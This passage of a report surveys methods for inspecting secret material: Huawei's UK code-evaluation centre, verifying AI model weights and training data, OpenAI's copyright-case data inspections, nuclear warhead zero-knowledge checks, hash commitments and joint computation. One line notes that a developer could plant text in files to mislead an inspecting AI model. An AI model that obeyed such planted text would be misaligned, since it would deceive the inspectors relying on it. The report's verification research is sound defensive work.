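The government disagreed. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Review* (2013) argued that Huawei employees would get fuller access to the company's code and engineers than outsiders, who would also run into the secrecy agreements Huawei had signed with hundreds of suppliers. It recommended an oversight board instead, which began work in 2014. The head of Britain's cyber security agency, a part of GCHQ, later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. According to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, GCHQ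 had the final say in any disagreement. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's head office was not interfering with the centre.

The auditors found no major problems, and the centre was clearly willing to embarrass its owner. In 2018 its 38 staff examined 39 products and reported several hundred flaws and other issues to British telephone companies. But Huawei still had some influence as the centre's owner. The board complained that a contractual matter in 2020 had in practice limited the government's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

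The secure building also slowed the work. Staff could do their core work only inside it, so pandemic restrictions helped cut product evaluations from 42 in 2019 to 24 in 2020.

### Matching the code to the network

Programmers use other software to turn a telephone exchange's source code into a binary, the version the exchange can run. This process is called a build. A build is reproducible if the same source code and tools always give the same binary. With a reproducible build, an inspector can build the code she has read and compare the result with the binary in the network. If their hashes match, she has read the source code for the network's binary.

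The British accepted a slightly looser standard, binary equivalence, which allows differences that the company can easily explain. One such difference might be a date stamped into the file during the build.

Huawei fell short of this standard for years. It did not begin releasing all the code the centre needed until March 2012, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee. The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* disclosed that head office had been sending Banbury only part of the source code. Huawei sent the code again in 2017, and every new package contained more than the one it replaced. But the centre still could not reliably turn it into the binaries that Huawei shipped. Engineers from both sides worked on four products and had made the build repeatable for one of them by the time of the report.

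No British company could use even that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. In its *Annual Report 2019*, the board said it could not be confident that the code the centre examined was exactly the code used to build the software in British networks. The cause was Huawei's build process. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools could produce different results from the same code. Components with identical version numbers differed significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei had rejected its findings.

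Britain's cyber security agency did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) announced that the report confirmed there were no back doors in its technology, but the report could not confirm this because the inspectors may have read different code from the code that was running.

An article in The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that much of the testing might be irrelevant to the equipment in use. That seems too pessimistic. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and British companies had to take emergency measures to protect their networks. An inspector can find ordinary mistakes by reading code that is similar to the code in use, but needs an exact match to rule out a deliberate substitution. The centre was therefore suited to finding careless programming, but not yet to detecting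 a back door.

The board's *Annual Report 2020* recorded equivalence for eight product builds. Each match was still a special project, and the work multiplied because Huawei supplied five versions of one 5G base station to four British companies. Huawei promised equivalence for everything it sold to British networks from December 2020.

It is hard to know whether Huawei kept that promise. In July 2020, after new American sanctions on Huawei's chips, the British government ordered Huawei equipment removed from the country's 5G networks by 2027. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that no annual report had appeared since 2021, although work at Banbury continued. By June 2024 the government had closed the oversight board, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

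### The equivalent question for model weights

An AI developer could let inspectors test one model in a secure room and run another for its customers. In principle, inspectors should be able to detect this easily by comparing hashes of the two models' weights, but it is difficult to get a hash of the customers' model from anyone other than the developer. British telephone companies had their own copies of Huawei's binaries, but AI developers usually keep their weights on servers they control. Secure enclaves could help by attesting to which model a server has loaded.

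The hashes may also differ for innocent reasons. Developers often round the weights to fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the hash. An inspector would have to repeat the rounding and compare the results, much as the engineers at Banbury rebuilt Huawei's software. She could also put the same questions to both models, but the answers would be weak evidence either way. They might differ only because a model's output is partly random, and they might be similar even if a hidden change affects the answers to a few unusual questions.

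Inspectors may also need to know whether the training records they read really produced the weights. They could try to check this by repeating the training, but they would need a budget like the developer's. Building a program from source code may take hours, whereas training a leading model can occupy thousands of chips for months. Even then, the weights might not match, because tiny rounding differences between the chips' calculations can add up.

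### Searching OpenAI's training data

Authors and newspapers that sued OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to find their own work in its training data. In September 2024 a group of authors that included Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates reached an agreement to inspect the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office. According to Futurism, OpenAI had never let outsiders see the data. TechStory reported that the readers could not bring in phones, and that they had to type their notes on a computer in the room without copying any of the data into them. OpenAI's representatives would supervise the transfer of the notes at the end of each day.

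Another court-approved protocol, the *Stipulation and Order* (2024) of 4 October, provided a secured laptop linked to a computer that contained the data. OpenAI had to show the data as it ordinarily kept them. This makes it harder for a host to select flattering data, but readers must find their way around files that engineers arranged for their own use. Anthropic agreed to help authors suing it with this problem under the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025). The secured computer would contain a directory of the training data and brief descriptions of its layout, which saves readers a lot of time while revealing very little.

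OpenAI set up two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* could search its training data. On 14 November, after the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one machine. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the original folder structure, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*. The newspapers said they could no longer use the recovered files to show where their articles appeared in the training data. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, reported that they had lost a week's worth of results.

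The newspapers' lawyers did not think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had asked for the change that caused the problem, and the two sides argued in court over whether the change had deleted the results or merely reformatted them, as Mealey's (2024) reported. Either way, the newspapers were vulnerable because their only usable copy of the results was on OpenAI's machine. The court could have had a neutral person store a copy each evening, after OpenAI had checked it for training data.

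The two sides also disagreed about who should search the data. The newspapers argued that OpenAI was in the best position to do it, using its own tools. That would have been quicker, but the newspapers would have had to trust OpenAI to search properly for evidence against itself.

They wanted the opposite when the dispute turned to 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered to search the conversations and hand over those that involved the newspapers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the offer and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and a district judge upheld her decision, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million records of its models' output, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those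 records dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models from repeating protected text.

Courts can also decide that a reading room is not enough. By February 2025 a California court had ordered OpenAI to hand over a full training dataset under security rules that the parties were to file in secret, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). In July 2026 the newspapers accused OpenAI of deleting billions of output logs and asked the court in New York to make it pay for some of the time their lawyers and experts had spent in the "Sandbox", the environment where they reviewed the material (The New York Times, *Motion for Sanctions*, 2026). A host that expected to pay for slow inspections would have a reason to provide faster machines and better tools.

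### How much people can read

GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee that nobody could read more than a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything. At 300 lines an hour, a fairly careful pace, one person would need about two working years to read a million lines once. A team can do that for an important product, but not for every new version. The HCSEC Oversight Board said the centre's analysts could not work effectively without tools that scanned all the code, and the centre built and improved its own.

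Training data are far too large for inspectors to read in full. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 7,600 years to finish a trillion words, and developers train large models on many trillions. Inspectors can only search the data or read a sample.

Searching works well when inspectors know what they are looking for, as the newspapers did. It works badly if the developer has translated or reworded the forbidden text, or if nobody can describe it in advance. Sampling doesn't require a description, but it is likely to find only common violations. If 1% of the documents break a rule, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If one document in a million does, the chance is about 0.03%. Neither method finds anything in a folder the developer has left out, just as the staff at Banbury could not examine code that head office had not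 sent.

Nobody can learn much by reading a model's weights, so inspectors would have to run the model in the room. They would need powerful computers and, preferably, their own testing software. The host could check that software beforehand, as hosts check inspectors' equipment in chemical plant inspections.

An AI model could also do some of the reading. It could run on the disconnected computer and read far more code or text than a team of people could, and the host could afterwards erase the model and everything it had stored. The inspectors would still have to choose a model that both sides trusted, which might be awkward if the best ones came from the company under inspection or its rivals. A developer could also plant text in the files to mislead the model.

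People can read the material themselves when it is short. A few vetted experts could read a developer's training settings, safety test results or data-filtering code in days or weeks. People might also have been able to read trading firms' source code, but an American proposal to make the firms keep it available for inspection failed. Experts who read a developer's training settings might remember them, so the developer could reasonably ask them not to work for competing laboratories for a year or two. The regulator would probably have to pay them for that time.

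## Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

The design of a nuclear warhead is a state secret rather than a commercial one, but the ideas behind inspecting a warhead without revealing its design could also protect trade secrets. Physicists have had to invent more exacting devices for these inspections than chemical plants or software companies have needed.

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle 1,000 warheads. The country could hand over fakes and keep the real ones, so inspectors need to know what is in the containers. Managed access doesn't help much, because the parts a host would want to cover are the parts inspectors need to check. Showing the warhead only in a secure room wouldn't protect the design, because an inspector would remember what she saw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids countries with nuclear weapons from helping others make them, so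 a host could not show its design even if it wanted to.

The United States and Russia have avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, and inferring the number of warheads from them, as Yan and Glaser explained in *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015). This doesn't work for warheads in storage. Murphy reported in *Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting* (2016) that the New START treaty of 2010 had no provisions for monitoring warheads once they were removed from missiles, so neither side could tell whether the other had stored, destroyed or even sold them.

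### Information barriers

Plutonium gives off gamma rays whose energies show which isotopes, or forms of the metal, it contains. Weapons-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239 with a little plutonium-240, but a government may consider the exact ratio of the two secret. In an information barrier, a detector measures the gamma rays, and sealed electronics calculate the ratio and show a green light if it is above an agreed threshold or a red light if it isn't. If the threshold is 10 to 1 and the true ratio is 15 to 1, the inspector sees a green light and learns only that the ratio is above 10 to 1.

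The United States, Russia and the IAEA planned to use such a device in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons so that neither country could reuse it in new ones. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the three parties first looked for an instrument that could not extract secrets. They found none and settled on an information barrier. It would check that a container held plutonium, that the plutonium had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and that its mass was above an agreed minimum.

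These tests could not show that the object was a warhead, since any lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass them too. The three parties had considered verifying warheads but thought it would raise far greater security concerns. The tests were adequate for their purpose, because plutonium under permanent guard can't go into a bomb, whatever its shape. They would be inadequate under a treaty that limited the number of warheads, because a host could pass off spare plutonium as a weapon.

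The Bush and Putin administrations lost interest, and the parties ended the initiative in 2002. The two governments never negotiated the agreements needed to put the system into use. The initiative's working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. That seems too optimistic, because Shea said at a Vienna seminar in 2014 that the parties had not resolved how each could trust equipment another had built, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

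### Who builds the box

The host must be sure that an information barrier leaks nothing (certification), and the inspector must be sure that it gives true answers (authentication). If the inspector supplies the device, the host will worry about a hidden memory or transmitter. If the host supplies it, the inspector will worry about a hidden switch that turns the light green. The inspector can't rule this out by opening the device after the inspection, because by then it has processed secret data.

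Philippe, Barak and Glaser's *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* says that project teams usually conclude that the host will supply the equipment. This makes certification fairly easy and authentication extremely difficult, because the inspector has to check the host's equipment in the host's building, perhaps with the host's tools.

Britain and Norway tried designing a box together without using any secret weapons information, because Norway has no nuclear weapons. Their battery-powered instrument, built from ordinary commercial components, checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold. In 2012 they tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on several hundred grams of plutonium at a time, and then improved its accuracy. They also wrote its software twice, once in a fairly readable language and once in code much closer to what the processor runs,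 to find out which was easier to authenticate.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) nevertheless calls the jointly designed instrument a research tool that would be challenging to use in practice. Both sides can agree on the plans, but the inspector still has to know that the actual device matches them, and she needs to know about its surroundings. In a 2010 exercise, British hosts would not tell Norwegian inspectors how the warhead containers were built. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether the host might fake the radiation reading, and they left without a suitable plan for inspecting the site.

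Philippe and colleagues suggest that the inspector could supply a box that the host uses once and never gives back. The host runs the inspection inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals, commits to the result without revealing it, and takes the box apart to look for tricks. If it finds none, it releases the result. This protects the host well, because even a rigged box can give only a yes or no. That answer could still reveal something other than what the host agreed to, such as whether the warhead contains more than 4 kg of plutonium, so the host needs to examine the box before releasing the result. The inspector is less well protected, since a host that dislikes the result could claim to have found something suspicious and refuse to release it.

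A secure enclave is in effect an information barrier for data, and it raises the same question of who built it.

### Adding up to a number both sides already know

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without recording its design. The method compares an object with a reference warhead by firing neutrons through both. Dense or thick parts stop more neutrons, so an array of detectors behind the warhead would normally produce a picture of its insides, much like an X-ray. The host prevents this by loading a starting neutron count into the detectors beforehand.

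Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, give the steps. With illustrative numbers for one detector position, they are:

1. The two sides agree on a target of 5,000 counts, which is what a detector would record with nothing in the way.
2. The inspector announces the angle and the detector positions she wants to measure.
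3. The host knows its own design and calculates that 3,000 counts will get through the warhead at this position. It secretly preloads two detectors with 2,000 counts each and covers them.
4. The inspector chooses which detector goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object she is checking.
5. Both objects receive the same dose of neutrons, and the two sides count the results.

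If the objects match, both detectors end up with about 5,000 counts, a number the inspector knew before she arrived. She learns that the objects match, but not that 3,000 counts came through the warhead.

The totals won't be exactly 5,000, because neutrons arrive at random. The typical spread is the square root of the target, or about 71. If a fake lets through 3,250 counts instead of 3,000, its total will be about 5,250. The excess of 250 is about 3.5 times the spread, and a genuine object would miss the target by that much only about once in 2,500 measurements. With a target of 20,000, the same 5% difference would be about seven times the spread, so longer measurements can expose smaller differences.

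The preloads also need some randomness. If the host put in exactly 2,000 counts every time, all the variation would come from the 3,000 that passed through the warhead, and the spread would be about 55 instead of 71. An inspector who saw enough totals could work out the secret number from the spread alone.

A dishonest host could try to preload a detector to suit the fake, which would need only 1,750 counts to reach the target. The inspector's choice in step 4 makes this risky:

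| Preloads the host prepares | Expected total behind the reference | Expected total behind the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Both suit the reference (2,000 each) | 5,000 | 5,250 |
| Both suit the fake (1,750 each) | 4,750 | 5,000 |
| One of each, and the inspector places them as the host hoped | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| One of each, and the inspector swaps them | 4,750 | 5,250 |

The host's best option is to prepare one preload of each kind, which works half the time but gives it less than a 1% chance of getting through seven rounds. Testing many objects together is quicker. If the inspector distributes 26 preloads at random among a reference and 25 other objects, a host with one fake has a 96% chance of being caught, assuming the measurements are accurate enough to show every mismatch. A host that fakes all 25 has the same chance of being caught, because it needs only the reference to get the right preload.

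Glaser and his co-authors chose detectors without electronics because electronics could be hacked. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays until someone counts it. The preloaded bubbles must look the same as the new ones, or the inspector could count them separately. In a computer simulation with a target of 1,000 bubbles, the team replaced the tungsten in a test object with lead. About 65 detectors were enough to miss fewer than 1% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of the genuine objects, which inspectors would test again.

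### From cubes to uranium

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried the measurement on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). They placed seven bubble detectors behind the cubes and added up ten exposures to reach a target of 1,191 bubbles. When the pattern of cubes matched the reference, the totals looked like random noise. The test clearly detected three altered patterns, in which the researchers had reversed the cubes, added a steel one or removed one.

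The fourth fake had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and the evidence against it was weaker. A genuine object would produce a result at least that unusual 1.3% of the time, so inspectors using a 1% threshold would have accepted the fake. More bubbles would make such a fake easier to detect. The experiment also measured each object from only one angle and used no nuclear material.

Measurements with high-energy neutrons don't reliably distinguish some materials, including different isotopes of the same metal, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with a cheaper grade of the same shape. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016), in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, proposed using gamma rays instead, because each isotope absorbs them at different energies. Their results came from a simulation. Murphy reports that two 21-second measurements of a model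 Soviet warhead could detect a set of standard fakes more than 99.9% of the time.

In this method the gamma rays pass through the warhead and then strike a foil containing some of the same isotopes. The foil absorbs some of the rays and gives off others, which the detectors record. A weak signal could mean the warhead contains a lot of uranium or the foil contains little. Only the host knows how the foil is made, so the inspector can't tell which. But if both sides keep the foil unchanged, she can compare the signals from the reference and the next object.

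In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) tested this with plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. They made fakes by replacing uranium with lead. A genuine object differed from the reference by 1.7 times the expected error, below their alarm level of 3. Fakes with all the uranium replaced differed by 7.9 to 10.7 times the expected error, and one with half replaced differed by 4.6 times.

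Real warheads are thicker than these plates. Vavrek and colleagues estimated that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million would need 15 to 20 minutes per angle for one type of uranium weapon and about five hours for the hardest plutonium design they considered. They acknowledge that the method isn't strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the whole disguised signal and might infer something from it. The host could add plates of the same materials in secret thicknesses, so that the inspector could work out only an upper limit for what the warhead contains.

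### Sandia's objections

In September 2014, specialists from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and a colleague from Los Alamos examined the neutron method. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) records their main concern about secrecy, which was that a failed test reveals part of the preload. If the neutron beam never came on in the example above, the detector would show 2,000 counts and the inspector would know that 3,000 get through the warhead. A slightly misplaced warhead would reveal its edges. Glaser and his co-authors promise secrecy only to a host that follows the protocol. This condition helps to deter cheating, but an honest host can also reveal information by mistake.

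Shuffling the detectors before counting them would hide where each mismatch occurred, though the size of the mismatches might still reveal something about the warhead. The host could also review the results first and withhold any that revealed sensitive information. But the inspector's random choice would then lose much of its value, since a cheating host could withhold the results that exposed the cheating.

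Inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake before they trusted it, but that rejection could reveal the preload too. The host could demonstrate a rejection with harmless objects like the steel cubes instead. That would prove that the detectors work, but inspectors would still need to watch the neutron source during the real test.

A cryptographic proof of this kind convinces only the person who made the random choices, because the host and inspector could fake the exchange together. The panel pointed out that other countries may want assurance that the two aren't colluding. An inspector from a third country could make the random choices, but the host would then have to admit another foreign inspector.

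The panel thought the random choice was valuable in itself because it gives inspectors confidence without requiring them to trust every part of the equipment. It could also work with other kinds of detector.

### Finding a genuine warhead to compare with

The neutron and gamma-ray methods both prove only that objects are the same. Marleau and colleagues noted that if every container were empty, they would all match. The inspector therefore needs some other reason to believe that at least one of the objects is a real warhead.

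The usual suggestion is to take the reference warhead from a missile that inspectors choose at random on a surprise visit. A country that relies on its missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to put fakes on many of them, but it might put fakes on a few if it could guess which ones inspectors would choose. Taking several warheads from a large missile field and checking that they match would make this much harder. The two sides would then have to guard the reference together for as long as they needed it, and they would need a separate reference for each type of warhead.

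Comparing objects with a reference is already practical when the host can be trusted. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) mentions that the American weapons plant at Pantex has used this method since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in containers. A later version of the system needs just 16 numbers from the gamma-ray measurement. Pantex shows that the physics works, but the United States was checking its own weapons with its own equipment.

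Inspectors who compare the hashes of AI models would also need a reference they could trust. A match between the model in a data centre and the model a developer submitted for testing is useful only if someone has tested the submitted one properly.

No treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge measurement to confirm that a warhead is real. The more recent *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes tracking warheads through cryptographic commitments, but this too has only reached the prototype stage. Governments would first need their weapons laboratories to test these methods on real designs, and they have little reason to pay for that without a treaty that requires it. Chemical inspectors do use an information barrier in their blinded software, but a leak there would expose a company's recipe rather than help another country build a bomb.

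## Cryptographic commitments and joint computation on secret records

Inspectors can watch a warhead until they finish measuring it, but a host that keeps its records secret can rewrite them before an inspector asks to see them. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by binding the host to the records before it shows them.

### Committing to a record

Patton and Podvig, in *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025), imagine a country with 300 missile silos that promises to keep 200 of them empty but doesn't want to reveal which. It lists the empty silos and commits to each entry in three steps:

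1. It writes down the record, such as "Silo D-96".
2. It adds a long random number, which it keeps secret.
3. It computes the hash of the record and the number together, and publishes the hash.

The country opens an entry by revealing the silo's name and the random number. Anyone can then compute the hash and compare it with the published one.

Without the random number, a rival could hash the names of all 300 silos and see which were on the list. A short number wouldn't help much. The ten-digit number in Patton and Podvig's illustration gives 3 trillion combinations of name and number, and a good graphics card, computing ten billion hashes a second, could try them all in five minutes. A 77-digit number would give far too many combinations to try.

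The country can't substitute another silo later unless it finds a second entry with the same hash. For a modern 256-bit hash, finding two entries that match would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make. Older hash functions can fail, though. In 2017, researchers made two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Doing the same with treaty records would let a host commit to one version and open the other.

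### One value for thousands of records

A list of hashes reveals how many records the host has. A hash tree avoids this by binding the host to all the records with a single value.

Suppose the host has 1,024 records. It commits to each one with a hash, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. After ten rounds of pairing and hashing, one hash is left, called the root, and the host publishes only that. Changing any record would change its hash and every hash computed from it, including the root.

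To open one record, the host reveals the record, its random number and 10 hashes, one from each level of the tree. The inspector combines them in order and checks that the result matches the root. The other 1,023 records stay secret. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to each opening, so a tree of a million records requires 20 hashes per opening.

### A sealed declaration for North Korea

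In talks with North Korea, the United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites at the start. North Korea had reason to fear that it would become a target list if the talks failed. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed that North Korea commit to the whole list at once and reveal it site by site.

Physicists had suggested similar ideas before. In 1990, Richard Garwin proposed using commitments to declare conventional forces in Europe. Glaser and Philippe (2017) argued in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* that nuclear states should commit to their inventories early so that they could later prove the history of particular warheads.

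The North Korean version uses a map grid with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart (a little over a mile north to south), which gives 151,200 points across the country and its surroundings. For each point, North Korea would enter a commitment in the hash tree, either to the details of a site or to the statement that there is none. Only 100 to 200 points would have sites, but all the commitments look alike, so the tree doesn't reveal the number. North Korean diplomats could bring the entire declaration to the first meeting as one hash on a piece of paper. Opening one point later would take 18 further hashes.

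They could also reveal the information about a single site in stages. An outer record would give the site's location, type and status, along with the hash of an inner record listing its warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. North Korea could then reveal where a storage site was and keep its contents secret until inspectors were about to visit. Each outer record would also include a random number from the other side, which would prove that North Korea didn't prepare the record before receiving that number.

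Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might prefer to choose the order in which it opens its records, starting with sites that foreign governments already know about. That would make the scheme easier for North Korea to accept, but accurate records for those sites provide little evidence about the secret ones. The talks collapsed in 2019 without any declaration.

### What a random sample can find

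Opening every record would give away all the secrets, so inspectors open some at random. If a share f of the records is false, each opening has a 1 − f chance of missing them. The chance that n openings find at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

The rarer the false records are, the more openings inspectors need:

| Share of records that are false | Openings needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
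|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of records an inspector must open to detect widespread cheating hardly depends on the total. Opening 300 records exposes 0.03% of a collection of a million, but 29% of a collection of 1,024. If only one of the 1,024 is false, the inspector has a 29% chance of finding it, so sampling is better at detecting widespread cheating than a single important lie.

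The host must commit before it can predict which records the inspector will open, and a refusal to open one has to count against it. Patton and Podvig suggest choosing silos with public random numbers from the University of Chile, which derives them partly from earthquake signals and data on Santiago's buses and trains. The country would draw a silo a day ahead, then open it for commercial satellites to photograph. They say a day is too short to remove a missile, but they estimate that removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile several more, so the margin is small.

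Their method also has trouble detecting duplicates. Suppose the country has only 150 empty silos, so 50 of its 200 entries are false. If it lists 50 loaded silos, each draw has a 25% chance of picking one. If it instead lists 50 of its empty silos twice, every silo it has to show will be empty. Patton and Podvig try to prevent this by having two entries opened at each draw, but the chance that both name the same silo is only about 1 in 400. The country could rule out duplicates with a zero-knowledge proof that all 200 entries are different.

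### Passports for warheads

Zero-knowledge proofs can also check whether a series of records makes sense. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* proposes a "passport" for each American and Russian warhead, a chain of entries recording where the warhead was, what crews did to it and which replaceable parts it contained.

Whenever a warhead moves or goes in for repair, the country that owns it commits to a new entry that includes the hash of the previous one, and sends the other country a proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. The rules might allow dismantlement only at certain sites, or require a particular rail journey to take between 72 and 80 hours. The other country learns that the change was permitted, but not what the change was or which entries belong to the same warhead.

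In one example, a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours, so Russia can't prove that the journey met the time limit. Russia instead proves that it has marked the entry as an exception, and it reveals the explanation. The United States can accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission.

At agreed intervals, each country also asks the other to open parts of some entries. The opened parts can reveal information about entries that remain sealed. If an entry shows that a warhead was undergoing maintenance in Texas, the previous entry must also have placed it there, because maintenance doesn't move a warhead. Negotiators would have to consider such inferences before agreeing how much to open.

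In tests, each proof took about 37 minutes to prepare and less than 25 milliseconds to check. At that rate, 10,000 updates a day would keep about 260 of the test machines busy, which a government could afford. Some of the computation is due to political distrust, because the system runs every record through both an American and a Russian hash function so that a host would have to defeat both to substitute a record. This protects secrecy less well, since a flaw in either function might expose the record. Philippe and colleagues recommend more elaborate ways of combining hash functions that protect against both substitution and exposure.

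The two countries would also have to create the starting values for the proofs together, because anyone who knew the secret numbers used to generate those values could forge a proof. The developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

### True records and complete records

A record that nobody has altered may still have been false from the start, and the host may have left other records out.

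Inspectors can test whether records are true by comparing a sample with the silos or warheads they describe. They can't find omissions this way, because they can only sample records that the host included in the tree. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't reveal omissions either, because it covers only the entries the host made.

The passport system takes its facts from each country's own inventory database. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* argues that a false database would be dangerous to maintain, because the country might lose track of a weapon or foreign satellites might reveal a discrepancy. This is a good reason not to falsify the whole inventory, but a country that wanted to hide 50 warheads could leave them out of the database and keep a separate list.

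To find omissions, inspectors have to start with an object and ask for its record. A warhead without a passport would be evidence of cheating, wherever they found it. The North Korean grid makes it easy to ask, because the United States could name the grid point for a valley it suspected and North Korea would have to open the record for that point. If the record listed a site, inspectors could wait to visit. If it listed nothing there, they would need a special inspection to check.

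This gives North Korea a reason to declare everything, but only if it believes the other side may already know about its hidden sites. Visiting 300 grid points at random would have about a 0.2% chance of finding a single hidden site. Asking about the right valley also reveals to North Korea what American intelligence knows, which is one reason governments have avoided challenge inspections at chemical sites.

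Omissions are easier to find when someone else has a matching record. A sale should appear in both the seller's and the buyer's accounts, so a seller who wants to hide it needs the buyer to leave it out too. Financial records often come in such pairs, but the two companies may not want to show them to each other or collect them in one place.

### Adding up secret figures

Sometimes a regulator needs only a total, not individual records. Before the financial crisis of 2008, regulators lacked the data to see how much risk the insurer AIG had concentrated in one market. Banks and insurers treated such figures as trade secrets. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposes that companies calculate the total together without revealing their own figures. Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation.

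Suppose three banks want to know their combined exposure to property loans, which is certainly less than $1,000 billion. Each bank privately sends each of the others a random number from 0 to 999. It then takes its own exposure, adds the numbers it received and subtracts the numbers it sent. If the result is negative it adds 1,000, and if the result is 1,000 or more it keeps only the last three digits. It publishes the answer:

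| | Secret exposure ($ billion) | Received | Sent | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 120 | 508 + 925 | 311 + 742 | 500 |
| Bank B | 250 | 311 + 604 | 508 + 67 | 590 |
| Bank C | 90 | 742 + 67 | 925 + 604 | 370 |

The published numbers add up to 1,460, and the last three digits give the true total of $460 billion. The random numbers cancel out because one bank adds each number and another subtracts it. An outsider who sees Bank A's 500 learns nothing about its exposure, since the right random numbers could have turned any figure into 500.

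The total still reveals some information. Bank A can subtract its own 120 and learn that the other two have 340 between them. If Banks A and B share their figures with each other, they can work out Bank C's. If a bank joins or leaves the group between two totals, the difference between them may be that bank's figure.

Abbe and colleagues tried the method on public data about property loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. They accept that a bank could enter a false figure and regulators would still need surprise examinations and penalties. They argue that banks would have less reason to lie because their figures would stay private. That seems right for a bank worried about its competitors, but a bank that wants to hide a dangerous position from its regulator would still have a reason to lie, and a false total wouldn't show which bank was responsible.

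In *Cryptography and the Economics of Supervisory Information*, a 2013 paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Flood, Katz and colleagues thought joint computation would be most useful between countries. National supervisors could calculate how far a few banks dominated a cross-border lending market without sending their banks' data abroad. The usual measure adds up the squares of the banks' market shares. Three equal banks score about 0.33, while banks with 80%, 10% and 10% score 0.66. If the score rose, each supervisor could use its existing powers to examine the banks in its own country.

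The paper also proposed publishing measures of financial stress that draw on confidential data. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland had found that such a measure was more accurate during the crisis than one based on public data. Joint computation would hide only the inputs, so the bank would also have to make sure that the published measure didn't reveal too much about a large firm. Flood and colleagues suggested adding random noise, but a very large firm may affect the measure too much for the noise to hide its influence.

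### Why supervisors have rarely used it

No bank supervisor appears to have adopted joint computation for its routine work, although the method is practical. Danish farmers used it in 2008 to set a price for sugar beet contracts without revealing their bids, and Estonia has used it to compile statistics on companies.

Estonia also came close to using it for tax inspection. In 2013 its parliament passed a bill requiring companies to report their invoices, so that the tax authority could match sales with purchases and find fraud. The president vetoed the bill, partly because it would create a database of "almost all of Estonia's business secrets". The software company Cybernetica then built a prototype that could match the invoices without revealing them, according to *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System* by Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues.

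Each company would split its figures into three random-looking shares. One would go to the tax authority, one to an association of traders and one to a separate government agency. Their computers would compare what each seller reported with what its customers reported, and reveal to the tax authority only which companies looked suspicious. The authority could then ask those companies for their full records.

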